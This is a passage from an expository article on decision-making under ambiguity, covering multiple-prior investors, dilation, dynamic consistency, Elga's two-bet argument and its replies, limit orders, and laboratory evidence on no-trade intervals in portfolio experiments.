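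where m is the smallest reference probability of any later outcome, and δ is the largest change that the news makes to any of those probabilities. News that leaves the reference probabilities unchanged therefore always widens the interval.

For example, suppose a ticket pays $1 in one of two equally likely outcomes, and the news raises the reference chance of that outcome from 0.5 to 0.52. With ε = 0.1 and P(E) = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the condition holds. The interval widens from 45–55 cents to about 43–61 cents. If the news had raised the chance to 0.7, the condition would fail, and the interval would become about 57–75 cents, which is still wider than the original but no longer contains it.

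The result depends heavily on the form of the set. By the same formula, five independent pieces of news, each with a reference probability of 0.5, would raise ε from 0.1 to 0.78. The investor becomes less sure with every observation, so the model poorly describes someone who expects to learn from data. Asano notes that this kind of set is restrictive and leaves more general sets for future research.

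### Plans that she would abandon

Dilation can make an investor's choices inconsistent over time. Before the toss, a risk-neutral maxmin investor buys the ticket at 45 cents, because its expected payoff is 50 cents under every prior. After the toss, whichever way the coin lands, the ticket's worst expected payoff is 10 cents, so she would sell it for 20 cents. Yet if she had to commit before the toss to either keeping the ticket or selling it at that price, she would keep it.

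Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, define *dynamic consistency* by comparing two plans that are identical up to now. If one will be at least as good as the other in every state at the next date, it must be at least as good today. The maxmin investor violates this because she will prefer to sell for 20 cents after heads and after tails, but prefers to keep the ticket beforehand. A Bewley investor who updated prior by prior would keep the ticket, since selling for 20 cents is not better under every prior.

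Epstein and Schneider show that a maxmin investor avoids the problem exactly when she updates prior by prior and her set of priors is *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if combining one prior's probabilities for the next piece of news with the updated distributions that other priors give after each piece of news always produces a prior already in the set.

The set in the coin example is not rectangular. Some priors in it give H a probability of 0.1 after heads, and some give H a probability of 0.9 after tails, but no single prior does both. A rectangular set must contain a prior that does both, and under that prior the ticket has only a 10% chance of paying. Enlarging her set to make it rectangular widens the interval before the toss to 10–90 cents, the same as after it. She then no longer buys at 45 cents, so she has no plan to abandon after the toss.

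Enlarging the set makes her choices consistent, but it also adds priors under which the coin and H are related, even though she knew that the coin was fair and independent of H. She now turns down a ticket that costs 45 cents and has a known 50% chance of paying $1.

Epstein and Schneider describe the same difficulty in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. The investor will learn first whether the ball is yellow, and later its exact colour. At first, she prefers a bet on "black or yellow", which has a known 2/3 chance of winning, to a bet on "red or yellow", whose chance may be as low as 1/2. If she learns that the ball is not yellow, black has a chance of at least 1/3 and red a chance of at least 0.4, so she now prefers the bet on "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets win. Her original preference therefore violates dynamic consistency.

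Replacing her priors with the smallest rectangular set that contains them removes the conflict by reversing her first choice. The lowest probability of "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 4/9, while that of "red or yellow" stays at 1/2, so she now prefers "red or yellow" and no longer makes the choice that led economists to the theory. She also stops buying a black ticket and a yellow ticket together for 60 cents, which she did in an earlier example, because the no-trade interval for the pair now runs from about 44 to 80 cents.

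Whether a set is rectangular can depend on the order in which news arrives. If the investor were going to learn first whether the ball was red, her original set would already be rectangular, and the pair would have its single price of 66⅔ cents. Her willingness to trade today would then depend on what she expected to learn first, even if she could not trade again until she knew the ball's colour.

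Epstein and Schneider consider dynamic consistency natural in many economic models, though they accept that ambiguity makes it problematic in some settings. One example is a quantity that rises or falls by one step each period, where the chance of a rise is only known to lie within a range. An investor who thinks about each step separately starts with a rectangular set of priors and does not have to enlarge it. Lin and Riedel's investor is similar because the stock's average return may change within its bounds at any moment.

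They also distinguish the distributions an investor thinks possible from the set of priors that represents her preferences, which also reflects how she reasons about later choices. On this reading, the coin investor need not believe that the coin is related to H. She acts as if it might be because she foresees how she will value the ticket after the toss. This explains the extra priors, but she still refuses at 45 cents.

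*Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) gives a related condition for investors whose preferences have no kink. Hill (2020) instead rejects the usual formal definition of dynamic consistency and argues that a better one removes the conflict with ambiguity aversion.

### Learning that narrows the set

Whether experience removes ambiguity depends on whether the thing an investor is unsure about stays the same. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, illustrate this with urns that hold five balls each. A coin toss decides whether one ball is black or white. The investor knows only that the other four include at least one of each colour. A ticket that pays $1 if a black ball is drawn has a no-trade interval from 30 to 70 cents, because one to three of those four balls may be black.

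If she keeps drawing from the same urn and replacing the ball, the fraction of black balls in her sample becomes a reliable guide to the urn's composition, and the interval shrinks towards a single price.

In another version, a new administrator replaces the four other balls before every draw, without knowing what earlier administrators did. She can learn little about the next urn from past draws. Even if she became certain that the ball chosen by the coin toss was black, the interval would run from 40 to 80 cents, as wide as at the start. Epstein and Schneider's model allows for both kinds of uncertainty. Her set of beliefs may shrink with experience or grow after surprising observations, and some ambiguity may never go away.

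They apply the model to an investor who learns about stock returns, and find that growing confidence leads her to invest considerably more over time. To gauge the size of this effect with the κ rule, suppose that the average excess return in her data is 5%, volatility is 20%, and she sets κ equal to one standard error of that average, which is 20% divided by the square root of the number of years. The table compares her with a Bayesian investor who has the same data and a risk aversion of 3, plans one year ahead, and treats the possible error in the average as additional variance.

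| Years of data | κ | Maxmin investor's share in stocks | Bayesian investor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 0% | 39.2% |
| 25 | 4% | 8.3% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 2% | 25.0% | 41.3% |

The Bayesian investor hardly changes her position, in line with earlier studies that Epstein and Schneider cite. The maxmin investor starts outside the market and enters once she has more than 16 years of data. In their model, she also hedges against what she may learn later, so her portfolio depends on how long she plans to invest, but these figures leave out that effect.

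### Owners who do not react to news or prices

Investors who own stock can also keep the same position while prices or news change, even though they usually have no reason to keep it exactly the same. In *Ambiguous Information, Portfolio Inertia, and Excess Volatility*, Illeditsch (2011) considers investors who receive news that is hard to relate to an asset's value. He finds that after surprising news they may not react to price changes.

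A simple example shows how this can happen. An asset has an expected payoff of 100, and the risk of holding n units costs an investor 5n². A forecast of 95 arrives, but she does not know how reliable it is. If she gives it weight w, the expected payoff falls to 100 − 5w, while the cost of risk falls to 5(1 − w)n² because she now knows more about the payoff. If she owns exactly one unit, the two effects cancel, and at a price p her gain is

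(100 − 5w) − 5(1 − w) − p = 95 − p

whatever w is. One unit therefore hedges her uncertainty about the forecast, although it still carries risk. If she thinks that w may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, she wants exactly one unit at every price from 91 to 94. There is a kink here too, but it is at one unit instead of zero.

Illeditsch also finds that small shocks to news can cause drastic changes in the stock price. Suppose the investor in the example is typical of all investors, and the price must make her willing to hold one unit. If the forecast is slightly above 95, the price must be close to 91. If it is slightly below 95, the price must be close to 94, because her worst case is now that the forecast is reliable, and a reliable forecast would leave less risk.

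*Information Inertia* (Illeditsch, Ganguli and Condie, 2021) describes a different mechanism, in which owners of an asset respond to its price but not to some bad news. An investor receives a signal that she knows is positively correlated with the asset's payoff, but she doesn't know how strongly. If the correlation is stronger, bad news lowers the expected payoff more but leaves less risk. Over a range of bad news, the correlation she fears most rises as the news gets worse, and the two effects on her demand cancel.

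The stock in the earlier example has an expected excess return of 5% and volatility of 20%. Suppose the correlation between the signal and the return lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the signal is 0.1 standard deviations below average, the worst correlation is 0.4. The expected excess return falls to 4.2%, and the variance of the return falls from 0.04 to 0.0336. With risk aversion of 3, the investor puts 41.7% of her wealth in the stock. If the signal is 0.15 standard deviations below average, the worst correlation is 0.6, the expected excess return is 3.2%, and the variance is 0.0256. She again puts 41.7% of her wealth in the stock, the same share she would hold with no news.

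| Signal, in standard deviations from average | Share of wealth in the stock |
|---|---|
| Above −0.05 | Above 41.7%, and higher for better news |
| −0.05 to −0.20 | 41.7% |
| −0.20 to −0.31 | Falls from 41.7% to zero |
| −0.31 to −1.25 | Zero |
| Below −1.25 | Short position |

The two flat ranges have different causes. For signals between −0.31 and −1.25, the stock's expected excess return is positive under some correlations and negative under others, so she stays at the usual kink at zero. For signals between −0.05 and −0.20, there is no kink at her position, and a change in price would make her trade. If a lower price raised the stock's expected excess return before the news from 5% to 5.5%, an investor with a signal of −0.1 would raise her share to 45.8%, while one with a signal of −0.5 would still hold no stock.

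Illeditsch and colleagues estimate a probability of between 8% and 20% that owners would ignore bad news about the stock market, using a 99% confidence interval for the correlation based on 84 observations. If such investors set prices, the market price would not reflect this news. The effect disappears if investors are risk neutral, or if the news concerns only a company-specific risk, which they can diversify away.

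The paper links this to the tendency of share prices to keep drifting in the same direction after earnings news. It cites Hui and Yeung, who found that the drift after revisions of analysts' forecasts comes from news about a whole industry, not a single firm. That fits the prediction, but Illeditsch and colleagues acknowledge that trades caused by news are hard to separate from trades caused by price changes, so direct evidence is hard to find. The exact cancellation requires normally distributed returns and maxmin preferences. Under other distributions, or with preferences that have no kink, investors react to the news, but much less than they would without ambiguity.

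## Is refusing both sides of a trade irrational?

An investor with a no-trade interval may refuse to buy a ticket from one dealer at 45 cents and also refuse to sell the same ticket to another at 55. She loses no money by refusing, but making both trades would have gained her 10 cents whatever happened. Critics of multiple priors consider this irrational. Whether they are right depends on what she knows when she decides and whether she judges the trades one at a time.

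### No certain loss

The usual test of a person's betting prices is whether they expose her to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that she accepts one by one but that together lose her money in every state. A gap between her buying and selling prices does not expose her to one. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gives the general theory, in which the highest price a person will pay for an asset is its *lower prevision* and the lowest price at which she will sell it is its *upper prevision*. For a risk-neutral maxmin investor who starts with cash, these are the lower and upper expectations, and the no-trade interval lies between them.

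An investor's previsions, the prices at which she will buy or sell, *avoid sure loss* if no combination of trades at those prices loses money in every state. Starting from cash, a maxmin investor accepts a trade only if its expected gain is at least zero under every prior in her set. The total expected gain of the trades she accepts is then at least zero under each prior, so together they cannot lose money in every state. The result also holds if she takes her existing trades into account each time. She then accepts only trades that do not lower the worst-case expected value of her whole position, so that value cannot fall below her starting wealth.

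A dealer could exploit an investor whose highest buying price was above her lowest selling price. The alpha-maxmin investor with α = 0.4 buys the asset that pays 1 or 3 at any price below 2.16 and sells it short at any price above 2.04. If she judges each trade separately, the dealer can sell her a unit at 2.15 and buy one from her at 2.05, for a certain profit of 0.10.

Walley also requires previsions to be *coherent*, which implies that the lower prevision of two assets together is at least the sum of their separate lower previsions, and it can be much more. If an investor puts the chance of an event H between 0.1 and 0.8, she will pay up to 10 cents for a $1 ticket on H and up to 20 cents for a $1 ticket against it. She will pay up to a dollar for the pair, because one of the tickets must win. If she values the tickets separately, she will pay only 30 cents in total, 70 cents less than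 the pair is worth.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, turned this kind of undervaluation into an argument against imprecise probabilities. He describes two bets:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

A person decides whether to accept bet A and is then immediately offered bet B. She knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about H in between, cares only about money, and values each dollar equally. Together, the two bets pay $5 for certain.

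Bet B amounts to buying a ticket that pays $25 if H is true for $10, and bet A to selling the same ticket short for $15. If the chance of H is q, the expected gains are

A: 15 − 25q,

B: 25q − 10.

Someone with a single probability q takes A if q is below 0.6 and B if q is above 0.4, so she always takes at least one. A maxmin investor whose probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8 has a no-trade interval for the ticket from $2.50 to $20, which contains both prices. Her worst-case expected payoff is −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B. If she judges each bet alone, she refuses both and gives up a certain $5. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person would do this, and he concludes that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities.

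But a maxmin investor who plans ahead does not refuse both. At her second decision, her worst expected results are:

| | Takes B | Refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| She took A | 5 | −5 |
| She refused A | −7.5 | 0 |

She will take B if she already has A, because B is then a hedge, and refuse it otherwise. When she decides on A, she foresees that taking it leads to a certain 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so she takes both bets. Elga includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory among those that permit refusing both, but maxmin permits this only if she applies it to each bet in isolation, which is called *narrow framing*. Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* also defends maxmin against his objection.

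### Does the planner escape Elga's other objections?

Elga considers several rules that defenders of imprecise probabilities might use to connect the two decisions. Under one, a person who refuses A narrows her range for H to between 0.6 and 0.8, and so accepts B. Elga objects that she would be changing her mind without evidence, like someone who becomes confident of rain because she has chosen to wear a poncho. Under another rule, she refuses A but plans to accept B, and then keeps to the plan. He replies that if she cares only about money, B offers her the same prospects whether she has refused A or never been offered it, so refusing B cannot be irrational in one case and rational in the other.

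Neither objection applies to the maxmin investor. Her beliefs about H never change, and she refuses B whether she has refused A or was offered only B. She accepts B only when she holds A, because holding A changes what she stands to gain or lose from B.

Elga also argues against rules that set exact betting odds. If a person's evidence is too vague to give H a precise probability, he asks, how can it determine exactly what she should pay for a ticket on H? He is criticizing a rule that uses the midpoint of her range, but the question also applies to maxmin. If her range is 0.1 to 0.8, she will pay at most $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and will sell it short for no less than $80. Maxmin keeps a gap between her buying and selling prices that a single probability would remove, but the two end points are as precise as any probability. Elga mentions that the range might have vague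 boundaries. Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that Elga's case against imprecise probabilities fails if imprecision is a form of vagueness.

Other philosophers reject Elga's premise. Isaac Levi held that a person may use different members of her set of probabilities in different decisions, and accepted that she might therefore refuse both bets. Elga finds this implausible but concedes that he has no further argument against it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

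Elga's example causes more trouble for a Bewley investor, even one who plans ahead. If she holds A, adding B replaces a gamble with a certain 5. That is better if the chance of H is 0.8 and worse if it is 0.1, so she cannot rank the two positions and would refuse B. Foreseeing this, she compares holding only A with holding nothing, cannot rank those either, and refuses A. She then refuses B for the same reason and ends up with nothing, although taking both bets is better under every prior. She avoids this if her status quo can be a plan as well as a holding. The plan to take both bets beats doing nothing under every prior, so she adopts it, and she keeps to it because no alternative beats it under every prior.

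### The cost of not knowing what comes next

The maxmin investor's solution requires her to know that B is coming. If B is a surprise, she refuses A and then refuses B. Suppose instead that she knows the chance r that B will follow, and that this does not depend on H. Her worst expected result from taking A is

5r − 5(1 − r) = 10r − 5,

so she takes A only if B is more likely than not to follow. If she has no idea how likely B is, and allows for r = 0, she refuses A.

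An investor with a single probability and linear utility can judge each bet by itself and never refuse both, because expected values add up. A risk-averse expected utility investor can make the same mistake as the maxmin investor if the stakes are large. With wealth of $12, logarithmic utility and a probability of 1/2 on H, she refuses both A and B when she considers them separately, but she accepts each at a tenth of the stakes. The maxmin investor who frames narrowly refuses both however small the stakes, because ambiguity has a first-order effect on her valuation.

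Elga's bets therefore show that maxmin is demanding, not that it is irrational. A maxmin investor has to consider her other holdings and the offers she expects to receive, or she will forgo sure gains.

### Orders placed before the price is known

In Elga's example, the investor hedges by making two opposite trades. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, show that she can also hedge when only one trade will take place, as long as she does not yet know the price. A *limit order* is an instruction to trade only if the price is above or below some level. Greinecker and Kuzmics use the term more broadly, for any rule that fixes in advance how much to buy or sell at each possible price.

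Suppose a risk-neutral maxmin investor has a no-trade interval from 1.8 to 2.4 for the asset that pays 1 or 3, and can buy or sell short at most one unit. The price is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.7 and carries no information about the payoff. She might submit an order that copies her usual behaviour, buying below 1.8, selling above 2.4, and doing nothing in between. She could instead submit one that buys below 2.1 and sells above 2.1.

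The second order adds a one-in-four chance of buying, at an average price of 1.95, and a one-in-four chance of selling, at an average of 2.25. If the asset pays X, the average extra gain is

¼ × (X − 1.95) + ¼ × (2.25 − X) = 0.075.

The payoff X cancels, so the second order is better on average whether the asset pays 1 or 3. She therefore prefers it, as would an expected utility investor who assigned H a probability of 0.55.

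With limit orders, the uncertain price determines which side of the trade an investor takes, so it takes the place of the coin that chooses between the two colours in Ellsberg's unknown urn. Greinecker and Kuzmics, following a point Howard Raiffa made in 1961, note that betting on the colour chosen by the coin always beats a bet with a known 49% chance of winning, even though an ambiguity-averse person might prefer the 49% bet to a bet on either colour alone.

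Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that if prices vary continuously or the investor's utility is concave, any limit order that an ambiguity-averse investor would choose is also best for some expected utility investor with the same attitude to risk. The result covers maxmin, Choquet, smooth ambiguity, multiplier and Bewley preferences, and it allows for ambiguity about how prices relate to payoffs. For a maxmin investor, the probability that makes the order best can come from her own set of priors, so it need not be extreme. If no expected utility investor would choose an order, some combination of stop-loss limit orders beats it. Each of these trades a fixed amount if the price is within a certain range.

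The theorem concerns one order at a time, and the matching belief can change with the circumstances. If the price in the example were equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.3, the maxmin investor would switch from buying to selling at 1.9, which makes her equally likely to buy or sell. An expected utility investor with an expected payoff of 2.1 would still switch at 2.1. Someone who observed orders under both price ranges could therefore tell the two investors apart, as long as neither investor learned anything about the payoff from the ranges.

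Dow and Werlang assume that the investor knows the price when she decides whether to trade. Suppose she submitted the order that buys below 2.1, and the price turns out to be 2.0. Buying now has a worst-case expected payoff of −0.2, and the chance of selling at a higher price, which made the order attractive, is gone, so she would like to cancel. If she can cancel after seeing the price, the limit order no longer commits her to trade, and the no-trade interval returns.

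An investor who always carries out her original plan does not need the order to bind her. Greinecker and Kuzmics conclude that she would behave like an expected utility investor whenever the price was uncertain beforehand. Dow and Werlang's result therefore applies most clearly to someone who faces a single known price and had no earlier chance to plan. It also applies to someone who makes a new decision at each price, using the worst case from that point on.

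### Sunk costs and unwanted information

Deciding afresh and keeping to a plan can lead to different choices, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that both approaches have absurd consequences. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after someone explained its implications. They think a person who makes Ellsberg's choices would be embarrassed to learn what those choices commit her to. Their criticism applies to complete preferences, such as maxmin and the smooth model, but not to Bewley's incomplete preferences.

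One of their examples, which *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) works out in numbers, involves an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. For a fee, an investor can arrange to receive $10 if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she chooses between a bet that pays $10 on black and one that pays $10 on red. With a fee of $3 and a set of priors that allows every composition, her plans have these worst expected results:

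| Plan | Worst expected result |
|---|---|
| Pay the fee, then bet on red | $3.67 |
| Do not pay, then bet on black | $3.33 |
| Pay the fee, then bet on black | $0.33 |
| Do not pay, then bet on red | $0 |

If she keeps to her best plan, she pays the fee and bets on red. If the fee were $4, she would not pay it and would bet on black. By the time she bets, her information and the possible winnings are the same in both cases, so her choice seems to depend on a cost she can no longer recover.

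Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the fee only determines which plan she follows, and that her bets would differ in the same way if the fee were zero. They differ because of the $10 she would have received for a yellow ball. That payment and a bet on red together gave her a known 2/3 chance of winning, and she keeps the bet on red after yellow is ruled out. "Sunk cost" is therefore a misleading name, but her choice still depends on an event she knows did not happen.

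Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that this kind of investor update her priors in whatever way keeps her original plan optimal. In the example, once she has paid $3, she discards every prior that gives red a probability below 1/6. Siniscalchi objects that she may perceive ambiguity after a piece of news in one decision problem but not after the same news in another, although ambiguity is supposed to depend on her information.

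The alternative is to decide again after each piece of news. If she does this without foreseeing that she will change her mind, she can lose money for certain. For example, she buys the earlier ticket, which pays if a fair coin and the event H match, for 45 cents before the toss and sells it for 20 cents afterwards, however the coin lands. The earlier guarantee against sure loss does not cover this case, because the toss lowers the worst-case value of her ticket from 50 cents to 10. Siniscalchi agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that such an investor is irrational, so they disagree only about investors who look ahead.

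An investor who looks ahead may pay to avoid information. Suppose she will receive $10 if the ball in the second urn is yellow, and can also pick black or red and receive $10 if the ball is that color. If she bets without learning anything, she picks red and has a known 2/3 chance of winning, worth $6.67. If she first learns that the ball is not yellow, she will pick black, because the chance of red may be zero. Judged before she learns anything, that switch lowers her worst-case expected winnings to $3.33. She foresees this, so she would pay up to $3.33 not to be told. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her to a statistician who refuses to look at the data.

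Siniscalchi answers that she is avoiding a future choice she disagrees with, not the information. If she could commit now to betting on red, the information would not hurt her. He gives a variant in which information is useful. Without it, she must choose between a bet that pays $10 on black or yellow and one that pays $10 only on red, so the highest expected payoff she can guarantee is $3.33. If she learns whether the ball is yellow and can commit in advance, she can take the red bet when it is not yellow and the black-or-yellow bet when it is. She is then paid on red or yellow, which guarantees an expected payoff of $6.67. Without commitment, she will take the black-or-yellow bet in either case, so the information does not help her.

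Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated this defence. They argue that a smoker throws away his cigarettes because he cannot reason away his craving, whereas a person can abandon a set of priors once she sees its consequences. Siniscalchi responds that if she has thought it over and kept her preferences, the critics are only stating their own taste for consistency. He is right that her behaviour follows from her preferences without contradiction, but that does not make the preferences good advice. Someone who has not yet adopted them could reasonably count the avoidance of information against them.

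The original test depends on what people would regret, which is partly an empirical question. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that 80% of their subjects remained ambiguity averse after hearing the case against Ellsberg's choices. But those subjects were reconsidering the basic choices, not the sequences that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that existing theories fail to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational, but thinks a rational person should seek choices that are robust to ambiguity instead of avoiding ambiguity. He holds that such choices depend on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that standard Bayesian theory does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people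 should form one.

### A misapplied rule of thumb

If Ellsberg's choices are a mistake, we need another explanation for why so many people make them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people are used to being cautious when someone else can manipulate the odds, and are cautious in the same way in experiments where nobody can.

That caution can produce a no-trade interval even with a single prior. Suppose a woman thinks a ball is equally likely to be red or black, but that there is a 20% chance the dealer knows its colour. A dealer who knows the colour offers to sell her a ticket on red only if the ball is black, and to buy one only if it is red. A dealer who does not know is equally likely to make either offer. An offer to sell therefore lowers her probability of red to 0.4, and an offer to buy raises it to 0.6. She refuses to buy above 40 cents or sell below 60, just like the maxmin investor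 in the first example. Stephen Morris argued in 1997 that expected utility theory allows such a gap whenever the other party may have private information.

Siniscalchi doubts that so many subjects, in different countries and age groups, could all be misapplying a rule of thumb. But a common habit would produce a common mistake, so we can't distinguish the two explanations by counting the people who make Ellsberg's choices. Experiments that remove the reason for suspicion are more informative. In *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, Chen (2024) had other subjects fill the urn, so that the experimenter had no advantage in information, and found that people then preferred the ambiguous bet. The paper also cites an experiment by Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets whose result conflicts with this. They filled the urn by dropping balls through a board of irregularly placed nails, which volunteers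 had hammered in without knowing what the board was for, and most subjects were still ambiguity averse.

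## Do people behave as the model predicts?

A dislike of unknown odds is not enough to confirm the model, because an investor with smooth ambiguity preferences also makes Ellsberg's choices but trades at every price except one. Better evidence would be an investor who could take a small position in an ambiguous asset but keeps her exposure at exactly zero as its price changes. She should also do this less when she knows the odds, since first-order risk aversion can produce a no-trade interval without ambiguity. Laboratory experiments can check both conditions. Household surveys provide less direct evidence because they mostly record whether people own shares at one date.

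### Three securities and fifty budgets

In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (2014), Ahn, Choi and colleagues gave 154 students and staff at Berkeley 50 portfolio choices each. There were three possible states, and for each state there was a security that paid one token, worth 50 cents, only in that state. Subjects knew that state 2 had probability 1/3, but knew only that the probabilities of states 1 and 3 added up to 2/3. In each round, a computer drew new prices at random, and the subject divided a budget among the securities by clicking on a graph. At the end, they paid each subject for one round chosen at random.

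A subject can avoid ambiguity by holding equal amounts of securities 1 and 3. If she has 30 tokens in each and 20 in security 2, she receives 20 with probability 1/3 and 30 with probability 2/3, whatever the separate probabilities of states 1 and 3. Holding more of security 1 than of security 3 is a bet on state 1 against state 3, so equal holdings correspond to the zero position in Dow and Werlang's theorem.

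If security 1 is slightly cheaper than security 3, a subject with smooth preferences who thinks the two states equally likely will hold slightly more of security 1. Since the prices varied continuously, she would almost never choose exactly equal amounts. A subject whose preferences have a kink at equal payoffs will choose equal amounts over a range of prices, so a cluster of portfolios with equal amounts is evidence of a kink.

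Her attitude to risk could still cause the kink. If she gives extra weight to low payoffs even when she knows the odds, which Ahn and colleagues call pessimism, her portfolios should also cluster where she holds equal amounts of securities 1 and 2, or of 2 and 3. Some subjects showed this pattern. Other subjects' portfolios clustered much more at equal amounts of securities 1 and 3, which suggests ambiguity aversion.

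Ahn and colleagues could not reject expected utility for 64.3% of subjects in their most general model. They classified 10.4% as ambiguity averse, 2.6% as ambiguity seeking, and 24.7% as pessimistic or optimistic about known odds, with some overlap. This first group may include people with a small kink, because a narrow interval would affect only a few of each subject's 50 choices.

### How wide is the interval?

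In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these choices without assuming a formula for the utility of money. For each subject and theory, they calculated a score for how far her budgets would have to shrink before her choices fitted the theory. A score of 0.95 means that, judged by that theory, she wasted up to 5% of each budget.

Their kinked theory values a portfolio at

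⅔ × α × u(lower) + ⅓ × u(x₂) + ⅔ × (1 − α) × u(higher),

where x₂ is her holding of security 2, and "lower" and "higher" are the smaller and larger of her holdings of securities 1 and 3. They compared this with the hypothesis that she has a single prior, under which all three states are equally likely. The kinked theory fitted 66 subjects better (42.9%), the single prior fitted 69 better (44.8%), and the two tied for the other 19.

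These figures do not separate people who have an interval from people who don't. The single-prior theory allows for pessimism, so some of the 69 may have a kink from their attitude to risk. The kinked theory also allows for ambiguity seeking (α below 1/2), although Dembo and colleagues find few subjects with α below 0.45.

The best-fitting α was typically just above 1/2, and for nearly all subjects it was below 0.65. To see what this implies for trading, start from equal holdings of securities 1 and 3, whose prices are p₁ and p₃. Buying a small extra unit of security 1 means giving up p₁/p₃ units of security 3. This helps only if 1 − α is greater than α × p₁/p₃. With the corresponding condition for the opposite trade, a risk-averse subject keeps equal holdings as long as

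1 − α ≤ p₁/(p₁ + p₃) ≤ α.

The middle term is the price of a bet that pays $1 in state 1, pays nothing in state 3, and is refunded in state 2. The table shows the no-trade interval for this bet. The last column is calculated by assuming that the largest amount of each security a budget could buy was equally likely to be any value in the experiment's range.

| α | No-trade interval | Rounds in which equal holdings are best |
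|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 cents only | almost none |
| 0.55 | 45 to 55 cents | about a fifth |
| 0.65 | 35 to 65 cents | about half |
| 1.00 | 0 to 100 cents | all |

The typical kink is therefore small. A subject with an α of 0.55 who knew nothing about the chance of H would refuse to trade the asset that pays 1 or 3 only at prices between 1.9 and 2.1. Under pure maxmin, that range would be 1 to 3.

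A person with a low α may be strongly averse to ambiguity but consider only a narrow range of probabilities possible. Dembo and colleagues point out that these choices cannot separate her attitude from her beliefs. An α of 0.55 fits someone who considers every division of the 2/3 possible and gives the worst case 55% of the weight. It also fits a pure maxmin investor who is sure that state 1 has between 45% and 55% of the 2/3. The second person could have a much wider interval for an asset she knew less about. When several values of α fitted equally well, Dembo and colleagues chose the one nearest 1/2, which makes the kinks look smaller.

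Neither theory fits every subject closely. Under the kinked theory, 39.6% of subjects scored above 0.9, compared with 44.8% under the single prior and 28.6% under expected utility. The share is 50.0% if each subject is matched to whichever of the first two theories fits her better, and 68.2% under a broader class of theories that treats states 1 and 3 alike and includes the smooth model. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model separately because its predictions are hard to check without a specific formula.

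Two subjects illustrate the difference. One held nearly equal amounts of securities 1 and 3 in almost every round, and her score was 0.660 under expected utility and 0.852 under the kinked theory. Another kept the two amounts close but not equal, as a smooth ambiguity investor might, and scored 0.871 under the kinked theory and 0.952 under the broader class.

A more flexible theory will fit almost any data better, so Dembo and colleagues also simulated subjects who chose at random but fit the single-prior theory as well as the real subjects did. Allowing multiple priors improved the real subjects' scores more than the simulated subjects' scores, so flexibility alone does not explain the improvement.

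### Trading among subjects

In *Ambiguity in Asset Markets* (2010), Peter Bossaerts, Paolo Ghirardato and colleagues used similar securities but let subjects trade with one another, so supply and demand set the prices. Across a range of prices, many subjects ended up with the same wealth in every ambiguous state. Ahn and colleagues report that sufficiently ambiguity-averse traders refused to hold ambiguous securities, and that differences in traders' attitudes to ambiguity affected prices.

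A trader can affect prices even if she stays out of the ambiguous bet. Suppose two traders together own six units of security 1 and four of security 3. If they were alike, each would hold three and two. If one insists on 2.5 of each, she has no exposure to which ambiguous state occurs, but the other must take on more by holding 3.5 and 1.5. The other will do so only if security 1 becomes cheaper relative to security 3.

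Sautua (2016), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*, objects that loss aversion could explain at least part of this result. In an earlier experiment by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues, several subjects chose nearly safe portfolios over a range of prices even though they knew that each of the two states had a probability of 1/2. Balanced portfolios are therefore weak evidence of ambiguity aversion unless the same people balance less when they know the odds. Ahn and colleagues could make this comparison because security 2 paid off with a known probability.

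The method of payment can bias results in the other direction. If a subject bets on red in one question and on black in another, paying her for one of them at random hedges her bets, like the coin toss in the earlier urn example. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) tested whether this payment method hides ambiguity aversion. According to Dembo and colleagues, the method roughly halved the measured aversion in an Ellsberg experiment. They consider the problem much smaller in the portfolio experiment, where subjects did not know what prices they would face next.

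The portfolio results also suggest that subjects judged the experiment separately from the rest of their lives. Most people have uncertain wages or other exposures far larger than the sums at stake. Under the preferences that Anthropelos and Schneider study, such an exposure removes the kink at equal payoffs if it is unrelated to the experiment. Subjects with these preferences who stayed at equal payoffs must therefore have ignored their other exposures, as the maxmin investor does when she frames Elga's bets narrowly.

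### Do people look only at the worst case?

In *Discriminating Between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2019) tested whether people also pay attention to the cases between the best and worst. They recruited 97 students at Tilburg University and used a deck of ten cards, five black and five red. Either one or four of the black cards were spades and the rest clubs, and either one or four of the red cards were hearts and the rest diamonds.

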